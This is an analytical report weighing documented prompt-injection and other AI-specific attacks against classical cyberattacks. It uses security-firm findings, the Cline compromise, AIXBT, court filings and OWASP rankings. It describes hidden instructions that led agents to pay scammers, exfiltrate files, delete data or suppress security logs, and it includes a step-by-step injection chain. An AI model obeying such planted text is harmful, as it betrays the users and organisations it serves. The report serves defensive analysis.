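In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its report *Fooling AI Agents* counts 24 injections in the page's code, all intended to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the scam. The attacker had labelled the various methods of hiding them, which suggests deliberate testing. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled such a system in actual use.

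The most common aims in Unit 42's data were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 published these percentages without totals. It rated severity by the action requested, so a sentence telling any AI that reads it to delete its database counts as critical. Google saw similar text and thought most of it was pranks or experiments.

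Zscaler, another security company, found two fraud campaigns in 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as the documentation for a Python package. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that coding agents looking for help would find it. In hidden text, the operator told the agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence or sending a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether. The operator had ten code repositories linked to similar sites.

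Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The request to buy a licence was much more convincing than a demand to print "cabbage", because such a purchase is a plausible step in a programming task. But the agent had no spending limit, and no real money was involved. Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact", which is an overstatement because the test had no victims.

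The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent was fooled. A Zscaler research director told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that the low prices might be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, victims might not notice or report the loss.

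The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present its fake site to models as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site as official when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An agent that compares a page with a reliable source is therefore better protected than one that has to judge the page without one.

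Forcepoint, a third company, also found injections on live websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that the same templates on several domains suggested organised tooling. Forcepoint may be right, but the wider study found heavy copying among site owners, who were mostly protesting against scrapers, and these templates may have spread the same way.

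These reports also overlap, so adding up the companies' findings would count some attackers twice. Unit 42 lists one of the sites that Zscaler attributes to the payment scammer it describes, and also lists a site from Forcepoint's list, as reproduced in OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

### Tools for sale

By July 2026, criminals were advertising tools that automate prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that the advertisements appeared on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

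One tool writes white text on a white background in an email, so that an assistant can read it but the recipient can't. Another creates an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with a hidden instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets. When Proofpoint's researchers scanned the file with VirusTotal, no antivirus product flagged it, because it contained no malicious code. However, the researchers doubted whether an agent would read the instruction where the tool had put it.

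The calendar tool exploits software that adds invitations automatically. An assistant that summarises the day's appointments will read the hidden text in the agenda even if the user hasn't accepted the meeting. In the example Proofpoint published, the text contained instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Sellers were also planning to put injections in online advertisements, which would let an attacker reach agents through other people's websites.

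An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not how many people paid or whether the tool works against a current assistant. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use these hidden prompts regularly or on a large scale. It suggested that criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked so well. Sophos staff made a similar argument about malware in 2022.

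Proofpoint sells email security and so has a reason to overstate the threat, which makes its statement that attacks were still uncommon somewhat more credible. However, the company didn't say how many emails it examined or how many injections it found. Two later articles, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August, and a report by Cybersecurity Dive, both draw on Proofpoint's research, so the three sources amount to one observation of the market.

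### What keyword searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search and Google's both began with known phrases in archived public pages, which leaves many gaps:

| What a search can miss | Reason |
|---|---|
| Unusual wording, or instructions in other languages | The phrases are not on the list |
| Disguised text | Lookalike letters, invisible characters or encoding break up the phrases |
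| Text that a script adds after the page loads | The archived code may not contain the finished sentence |
| Instructions inside images | The search reads only text |
| Pages altered for AI agents alone | The site can show an archive's crawler a harmless version |
| Social media and pages that require a login | Common Crawl leaves most of them out |
| Email, shared documents and private code | They are not on the public web |
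| False information without any instruction | There is no typical phrase to search for |

Attackers already use some of these methods. The fake advertisement for military glasses included encoded text, lookalike letters, several languages and a script that assembled instructions in the reader's browser. A keyword search might still have found that page because the attacker had also tried simple versions of the instructions, but it could easily miss a page from a more confident attacker who used only one disguise.

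Skilled attackers have the most reason to avoid well-known phrases, so the injections that keyword searches miss may be more dangerous than the ones researchers found. Nobody can estimate from the keyword results how many injections the searches missed. The study of phishing pages had the same limitation. Google said it would study social media separately, which would close one of the gaps.

### Why the web counts say little about targeted attacks

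The estimate for a million random pages depends on how rarely an agent comes across an injection. A targeted attacker can send the injection to the agent, so the number of injections on the public web doesn't affect the result. Suppose an attacker emails 2,000 employees, and the company's assistant later retrieves the message for 10% of them. If each of those 200 readings has a 0.5% chance of success, the attack would succeed once on average.

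The same applies to code repositories and shared documents. A coding agent asked to fix a bug will usually read the bug report, and an assistant asked to review a contract has to open it. The attacker only needs to know or guess the agent's next task.

Compliance rates for injections found on the web may be a poor guide to how often attacks on a particular company work. About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found told the model outright to drop its task, and developers have trained models to resist such instructions. Most were also fixed text written for any machine that read them. Someone attacking a particular company can choose a request that fits the company's work, test it on the same commercial assistant the company uses, and revise it after each failure. In laboratory tests, attacks adapted in this way succeeded far more often than attacks from fixed lists.

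However, a targeted attack takes more work than adding a line to one's own website, and most companies may never be worth the effort. Outside researchers also have the least data on private mailboxes and repositories. The companies that run them could count how many suspicious messages arrive, how many an assistant reads, and how often it then follows the instructions in them.

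## Which AI-specific attacks have done documented harm?

Criminals in China got false faces past a government face-recognition system and issued fraudulent tax invoices worth tens of millions of dollars. Of the well-documented AI-specific attacks, this one involved the most money. Attacks on language models have attracted more attention but done less confirmed damage. In the most serious of these, someone used a stolen credential in February 2026 to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding tool. The thief probably gained access through a prompt injection, though nobody has proved it, and the altered version did little harm.

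Four questions help to separate harmful attacks from experiments, accidents and rumours:

- Did the attacker intend to harm or cheat someone?
- Did the attack need its AI-specific step?
- Has the victim or an investigation confirmed the harm?
- Could the attacker have done as well by a classical route?

An attack can depend on its AI-specific step even if a stolen password would have produced the same result, so we have to ask separately whether the attack depended on that step and whether a classical attack would have produced the same result.

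| Case | Malicious? | AI-specific step needed? | Confirmed harm | Classical route as good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition tax fraud, China | Yes | Yes | False invoices worth about $76 million | Perhaps, with help from an insider |
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | For some posts | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot; no published loss | Hijacking the account would have worked but was harder |
| Copying of Claude, reported 2026 | Deceptive, if Anthropic is right | Yes | Millions of queries; no published loss | No, stealing the model itself is much harder |
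| Amazon Q, 2025 | Yes, though the intruder claimed to be making a point | No | None; the code failed to run | Yes |
| Cline, 2026 | Yes | Probably, to get in | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Only with another way in |
| AIXBT, 2025 | Yes | Probably not | About $106,000 | Yes, the thief reportedly used one |
| Court filings in Brazil and Connecticut | Yes | Yes | None | No close equivalent |
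| Alibaba Cloud's prompts, 2026 | Disputed | Yes | None known | For some of the data |

### Face recognition, Tay and the copying of Claude

According to press reports of the Chinese prosecution in 2021, two suspects got their deepfakes past the face check by using modified phones that sent the fake video to the tax system instead of the camera's picture. Modifying a phone is a classical technique, but the attack would have failed if the system had rejected the fake faces.

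MITRE's catalogue of attacks describes the usual figure of $77 million as money the criminals collected, but press reports give about 500 million yuan ($76 million) as the value of the false invoices. Companies buy false invoices to reduce their taxes. If each invoice supported a claim for 13% value-added tax, for example, the government would have lost at most 65 million yuan (about $10 million), which would still be a large loss.

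Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Raff and colleagues call this an attack but left it out of their case studies because people carried it out by hand, though that makes no difference to the harm. A better reason for doubt about this example is that Tay would repeat a user's words on request, so some of the offensive posts did not depend on anything it had learned. The documented harm was to Microsoft's reputation, and the company published no financial loss.

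In 2015, Google's image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Raff and colleagues also describe this case as an attack. It did harm, but it was an ordinary error that a user noticed, and there was no attacker.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models by training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to prevent the copying. Providers instead have to detect that many accounts are working together.

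Anthropic said it identified the companies from evidence such as internet addresses and details of the requests, which outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its figures measure the volume of copying, but they don't show how much the other companies' models improved or how many customers Anthropic lost as a result.

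Extraction through paid queries can be both an attack and a breach of terms. The method is AI-specific, but a customer who openly buys answers and trains a competing model on them has broken a contract without breaking into a computer. False accounts make this worse, since the provider might have refused to sell to the real buyer. If Anthropic's account is right, the copying involved deception as well as a breach of terms. It still differs from stealing the model's parameters, because the provider may receive fees for the queries.

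### A malicious prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an intruder added a malicious prompt to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension in the Visual Studio Code editor. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* describes the addition as data-wiping code and reports that the extension had nearly one million installs.

The intruder got in by a classical method. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, found that an access token in its build system had wider permissions than it should have. The intruder used it to add code to the extension's public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Amazon's release process then included the code automatically. The security site BeyondMachines attributes the breach to poor supervision of the process for accepting changes from strangers. Both explanations could be right if a stranger's change exposed the token.

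Amazon released the code to users, but a syntax error kept it from running. OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* repeats Amazon's statement that the error prevented any changes to services or customers' systems. BeyondMachines reports that the intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". The intruder may have made the error by accident or as a precaution, so the failure doesn't show whether they wanted to delete anything.

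In this case, the intruder had already changed the program that gives the assistant its instructions, so they didn't need to trick a model into treating an email or web page as an instruction. The case still often appears in discussions of prompt injection. With the same access, the intruder could also have added an ordinary command to delete files, which would have been more reliable than asking a model to do it.

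Attackers used victims' assistants in a similar way the following month. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), malicious versions of the software package Nx started Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on developers' computers with their safety checks turned off. The attackers used the assistants to look for credentials and send them out. This was an AI-enabled attack, since the malicious package was running before any model became involved.

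### How someone published an unauthorised version of Cline

Cline's developers also use GitHub, where in December 2025 they added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of the incident, compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands.

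Security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how an outsider could use the agent to publish an official release of Cline. He describes the method in *Clinejection* (2026):

| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| The title of a bug report tells the agent to install a helper package | Prompt injection |
| The package runs the attacker's code during installation | Classical |
| The code fills a shared store of temporary files with over 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the genuine files | Classical |
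| The code replaces them with altered files that the nightly release process will load | Classical |
| The altered files steal the credentials for publishing Cline | Classical |
| The attacker publishes a new version | Classical |

The agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no publishing credentials. It was dangerous because it shared temporary files with the nightly release process.

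Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The same model had resisted most single attempts in Gray Swan's test. Khan's injection probably worked better because installing a package is a normal step in programming and because Cline's software pasted the bug report's title directly into the agent's instructions. A model trained to resist instructions in web pages and emails may be less resistant to those in its own task description.

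Cline had several chances to prevent the attack. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but the company did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token and left a stolen one active. Khan forwarded an anonymous message claiming that stolen credentials still worked, but Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

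That version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. This is plausible because a report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the package's usual rate as around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. But the headline overstates the estimate, because 4,000 downloads could mean far fewer machines. Automated systems also download packages, and one developer may download the same package more than once.

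Rizwan says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Snyk is more cautious because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, which would help an intruder who could send it instructions, but Snyk doesn't report that anyone used it this way. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data, and the security advisory rates the incident as low severity. The thief could have done much more damage if Cline had also left the credentials for its editor extension active, since the extension had more than five million installs.

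Sources differ on how certain it is that the thief used prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the temporary files between 31 January and 3 February, before he published the method. He calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but says that the thief's starting point is unclear. In the AI Incident Database, the thief only "reportedly" exploited prompt injection, while Snyk and the blog post that LWN quotes treat it as established. A bug report that misled the agent, or a record of the commands the agent ran, would be much stronger evidence.

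Attackers have achieved similar results without a language model. In December 2024, attackers exploited a faulty GitHub configuration to publish malicious versions of a package called Ultralytics, a case Snyk compares to the one at Cline. At Cline, however, an outsider who didn't use the agent would have needed another flaw or a developer's account. If the thief did use the agent, they needed prompt injection to get in, and the classical weaknesses then determined how far they could go.

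### Money taken from cryptocurrency agents

Cryptocurrency agents are attractive targets because they may control a wallet, and their owners usually can't reverse a payment. Two well-known cases involved real money, but neither is a clear example of theft by prompt injection.

In November 2024, a player in a game got an AI agent called Freysa to hand over a prize of about $47,000 that its developers had instructed it never to release. The winning message tricked the agent into treating its function for sending money as one for receiving it. The case shows that text alone can make an agent give away money, but it was not a theft, because the developers had invited people to try and charged them for each message.

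In March 2025 an AI agent called AIXBT sent a stranger 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, then worth about $106,000. Its operator said the attacker had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and added malicious messages there. If that is right, the break-in was the important step, because someone who controls an agent's dashboard has much less need to trick the model.

The payment scam that Zscaler found has the opposite problem, because the attempt to trick agents is clear but no loss is confirmed.

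### Hidden text in court filings

People have also tried to influence software that reads court documents. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil in which lawyers told any AI system reading it to contest it only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The court's system detected and blocked the instruction. Contesting a petition is normally the other side's job, so the lawyers may have hoped to influence their opponents' software too.

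A man who sued without a lawyer in Connecticut, in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, used white text in his court papers to tell any AI system reading them to side with him and to regard an earlier ruling as mistaken. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and it took away his right to file electronically.

Both attempts were dishonest, and the instructions were there only to influence a model. There is no evidence that either affected a decision. But courts can report hidden text only when somebody finds it, so the known cases may mostly be the clumsy ones. Smith thinks an opposing lawyer is more likely than a judge to put such a document through AI software. If hidden text made that software leave something out of a summary, the lawyer might never know.

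### Alibaba Cloud's requests for information

In early December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud was returning unusual error messages to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the messages came in response to ordinary requests through the company's official command-line tool. They asked the agent for:

- the computer's login name and the user's email address for code changes
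- its public internet address and details of where it was running
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

The developer reported that the connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud, and that another program received the same messages when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. This suggests that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's service and not from a tampered copy of the tool. However, he ran all the checks from one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

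Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages. It said the developer's frequent requests had triggered a security measure against suspected automated abuse, and it promised to stop sending such prompts. This doesn't explain why the developer had also received the message after a single request. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the information, and the company did not say whether it had received any.

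Alibaba Cloud described its prompts as a defence, as do website owners who use hidden text against scrapers. But it used them to ask for private information that the developer's requests did not require, and a service can block suspicious traffic without asking an agent to disclose its user's instructions. I therefore count the case as a real attempt to obtain data through prompt injection, although the company's motive is disputed and no harm is known. Alibaba Cloud could have written its own tool to collect some of the information, such as the login name, but the easiest way to get the agent's instructions was to ask the agent.

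### An unconfirmed story about security logs

The French technology site Clubic published an account from Adrien Merveille, a technical director at the security company Check Point. A company had reportedly used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent not to log traffic from a certain internet address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and a later message told it to return to normal.

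Merveille did not name the company, and the article includes no date, log entries or estimate of the damage. Check Point also sells protection for AI systems. The attack is possible, because attackers can write what they like in some fields of a web request. But the agent would also have needed permission to change what the company recorded, and reading logs should not require that.

If the story is true, the company should be able to produce the instruction from the logs where the agent read it, unless somebody deleted it. Until the company or an investigator confirms what happened, the story is a warning about a possible attack and should not count as documented harm.

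### Why OWASP still ranks prompt injection first

In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published a new top ten for applications that use language models (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection came first for the third time. However, Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had used only its incident data.

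OWASP had based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For this one, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project's software sorted 6,639 of them, or 86%, and the others lacked enough detail. The practitioners' vote then counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter:

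score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

A strong enough vote can keep a risk in first place even if the incident data gives it no support. If each part is scored from 0 to 100, a risk with 100 from the voters and 0 for incidents would get 75 overall. A risk with 100 for incidents would need more than 66.7 from the voters to overtake it. The project's leaders chose these weights to keep one unusual year of data from overriding the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

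Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the vote and the incidents agreed or differed:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Incident data compared with the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Much lower |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 | In agreement |
| Excessive agency, or giving a model too much power to act | 6 | 3 | Largely in agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Much higher |

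OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents in public databases to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer succeed. This is plausible, because safeguards blocked many attacks in Anthropic's tests. But the number would also be low if criminals preferred easier methods, as Proofpoint suggested, or if victims did not notice the attacks. The data therefore can't establish Invicti's claim that low counts "mean the defenses are working".

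Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that attackers' methods were improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, successful attacks should become more common unless other safeguards around the models stop them, which makes the explanation harder to accept. OWASP says that it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, but those incidents contradicted the experts' ranking of prompt injection, and the experts kept it.

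The incident data also includes cases in which no attacker did harm. Vulnerability databases include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them, such as EchoLeak. Misinformation ranks highly on incidents because models often give wrong answers without being attacked. Clubic mentions a transport company whose chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund, and the customer sued and won. Companies should worry about such errors, but counting them doesn't show how often attackers succeed.

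The categories also overlap. Prompt injection is a way of attacking a model that can result in another category, disclosure of sensitive information. The Cline case could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software before it reaches users. If OWASP's software gave each record only one category, it may have counted some attacks that began with prompt injection under a different risk.

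## How do they compare with classical cyberattacks?

Classical attacks cause thousands of confirmed data breaches and billions of dollars in reported losses every year. The main annual reports on breaches and online crime don't count AI-specific attacks separately, so some may be counted under other categories. But the documented AI-specific attacks are so few and so small compared with the classical totals that miscategorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

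### How attackers get in and what victims lose

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Verizon, a telecommunications company, collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. In both, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software vulnerability:

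| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email | 16% for all phishing | 6% |
| Phishing by voice | Not separate | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another attacker had already gained | Not separate | 10% |

Mandiant's percentages cover only the cases in which it could identify the way in.

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion, 85% of which came from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, cost over $3 billion, and fake technical support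 cost over $2 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

Many people wouldn't call an investment scam a cyberattack, even if the victim met the scammer online, but subtracting all the fraud still leaves about $3.2 billion. That is roughly 40 times the value of the false invoices in the Chinese face-recognition case, the largest well-documented AI-specific attack.

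### Where an AI-specific attack would appear in these counts

Verizon sorts the actions behind each incident into seven categories: malware, hacking, social attacks, misuse, physical actions, errors and environmental events. None is specific to AI, so a prompt injection that leaked data would probably count as hacking. Mandiant counts a case as an exploit if the attacker used a vulnerability on the public CVE list, and EchoLeak is on that list. If a criminal had used it to get into a company, the case would have been included in Mandiant's 32% for exploits, alongside attacks that used ordinary bugs in business software.

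In Mandiant's cases, attackers used AI-themed bait, stole credentials for AI applications and targeted companies that develop AI. The malicious program QUIETVAULT used victims' own AI tools to search computers it had already infected, as the malicious Nx packages did. Mandiant also warns about distillation but doesn't say how often it happens.

Mandiant says it doesn't consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". That remark is about attackers' use of AI, so it doesn't rule out attacks on models. Still, Mandiant's investigators described AI in detail, and they would probably have mentioned break-ins through a victim's model if they had seen many.

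The FBI added a section on AI-enabled attacks to its report for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos, all of which deceive people. The AI complaints account for about 4% of all reported losses. They average about $40,000 each, compared with about $39,000 for all fraud complaints, so the scams that victims linked to AI were not noticeably more expensive. Victims can't always recognise a cloned voice, and the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

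CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Its summary doesn't show how many of the flaws are in AI products, or how many of those are ordinary software bugs.

### Ordinary weaknesses in AI systems

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) offers a partial comparison, based on a study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes of these breaches, at 27% each, were errors in setting up cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Together, the two causes would account for just over half of these breaches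 if no case involved both.

Most of these are classical weaknesses, although an attacker could also compromise a plug-in through prompt injection. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes many of the breaches to the surrounding systems rather than to flaws in a particular model. It adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. Most of the other organisations lacked them too, since only 40% of all those in the study said they had access controls on AI models and data.

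An attacker can reach an AI model through an old kind of bug, as a test of McKinsey's AI assistant, Lilli, shows. More than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm use Lilli. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, sent an AI agent to attack it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent started without a password or inside knowledge and gained full read and write access to Lilli's database.

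CodeWall's agent used SQL injection. McKinsey's software passed the values in each request to the database safely, through parameterised queries, but copied the names of the data fields straight into the SQL command. The blanks in a parameterised query hold only values, so a developer has to check field names another way, for instance against a list of permitted names. The agent put SQL into a field name and used the error messages to adjust its next request. After 15 rounds, the database was returning real data.

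CodeWall said the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held 3.68 million document passages that Lilli used to answer questions, and Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it behaves.

An attacker with write access could have replaced those instructions with one database command, without changing the program. The new instructions would have affected everyone whose questions reached the model with that prompt. They might have told Lilli to recommend a certain supplier or to hide confidential details in links. This would probably have been more reliable than hiding instructions in a document, because models are trained to resist such instructions. The attacker could also have changed the stored passages, and Lilli might then have repeated false information while following its normal instructions.

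CodeWall said an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but did not claim to have done so itself. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them on 1 March 2026, and said an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, thinks CodeWall probably found a serious vulnerability but overstated what it had demonstrated, because being able to reach data isn't the same as taking it. An attacker can count millions of messages in a database without reading them. Kiledjian also doubts whether McKinsey's rules for outside researchers allowed this kind of test.

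A company that checks only its program code for tampering could easily miss altered prompts. But The Decoder overstates the problem when it writes that nobody would have noticed them, because a database can record changes, and a company can compare its prompts with saved copies.

CodeWall's test used AI to exploit a classical flaw, and its AI-specific consequences remained hypothetical. In the Cline case, the attacker probably started with prompt injection and then used classical weaknesses to publish the altered software.

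### What an "AI attack" total can contain

In November 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments at financial companies. The attackers altered business records or approvals so that legitimate systems sent the money, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). India's cybercrime centre said criminals had got in through unpatched software and misconfigured servers. CERT-In did not say how much money the attackers took, and neither agency reported that they had misled a bank's AI.

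Someone collecting "AI attacks" could include this case along with very different ones:

| Case | Did the attacker use AI? | Did the target use AI? | Did the attack exploit a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in India | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scam call with a cloned voice | Yes | No | No |
| CodeWall's test of Lilli | Yes | Yes | No |
| The "torchtriton" package | Not reported | Yes | No |
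| EchoLeak | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

A total of five "AI attacks" would then contain one known AI-specific attack, EchoLeak, which researchers built and which has no known victims.

Verizon's figure of 31% shows how such a total can change meaning as people repeat it. In the report, it is the share of breaches that began with a software vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI, and the chart behind it leaves out breaches caused by errors or misuse. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives it as the share of all breaches that start with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". The same day, Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) turned it into a count of AI-related breaches. Three days later, Thailand's national response team,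 ThaiCERT, published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline puts AI-assisted attacks at 31% of recent breaches.

CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers believe organisations' failure to keep up with patching explains the rise in vulnerability exploitation better than AI does. The typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before.

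Some of the report's evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed how attackers used AI in real operations. Verizon found that AI mostly helped with familiar methods. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used a technique with at most one known earlier example. But all this evidence concerns AI as a tool, and nobody can work out from the 31% how many attackers exploited a model.

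IBM's cost figures also seem to combine different kinds of attack. Joos (2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for the rest. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If *s* is the share that involved AI, then

5.33*s* + 4.70(1 − *s*) = 4.99,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.46. IBM says that about 25% of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and the law firm Alston & Bird gives the share involving AI models and applications as 21%. Together these make 46%. The match could be a coincidence, because the two shares have slightly different bases and some breaches may belong to both. But it suggests that "involving AI" covers attackers who used AI as well as attacks on AI systems, including those that began with a badly configured cloud service. The extra $630,000 is therefore not the cost of an AI-specific attack.

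IBM's main announcement calls these attacks AI-enabled, but its *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) calls them "AI-generated". The new average cost is $4.99 million for all breaches and $6 million for AI-enabled ones. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) misreported these figures as a rise in the average cost of a breach from $4.99 million to $6 million in a year.

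### The two kinds of attack on six measures

In this table, "measured" means somebody counted or timed real cases, though perhaps not a representative sample. "Estimated" means the figure comes from a survey, an experiment or a few examples. "Unknown" means none of the reports compared here gives a general figure.

| Measure | Classical attacks | AI-specific attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | **Measured:** most of Verizon's 22,000 confirmed breaches | **Unknown:** IBM's 21% also includes classical attacks on AI systems |
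| Loss | **Measured:** billions of dollars a year in reports to the FBI | **Estimated:** $5.89 million per prompt injection breach in IBM's survey; total unknown |
| Attacker's cost | **Estimated:** thousands of dollars, according to IBM | **Estimated:** under $100 in some experiments; tools advertised from $150 a month |
| Ease of detection | **Measured:** attackers were present for a median of 14 days before detection | **Unknown** |
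| Time to repair | **Measured:** a median of 43 days to fix flaws on CISA's list | **Estimated:** about four months for EchoLeak; no general figure |
| Reach of a single flaw | **Measured:** at least ten groups exploited one SAP flaw | **Estimated:** the same forged-data attacks worked on several companies' products; no known victims |

Classical attacks clearly account for most recorded attacks and losses, and moderate mislabelling would not change this. If 1% of Verizon's breaches were AI-specific attacks that investigators had misclassified, there would be about 220 of them in a year, far more than the known cases. Breaches through software vulnerabilities would still outnumber them by about 30 to one.

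Classical attacks have also harmed many organisations at once. Mandiant tracked at least four groups that probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before a fix existed, and six more that used it afterwards. In another case, attackers stole access tokens from one software provider and used them to enter its customers' systems. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier. A weakness in a popular language model could affect as many companies, though the damage would depend on what each company allows the model to do.

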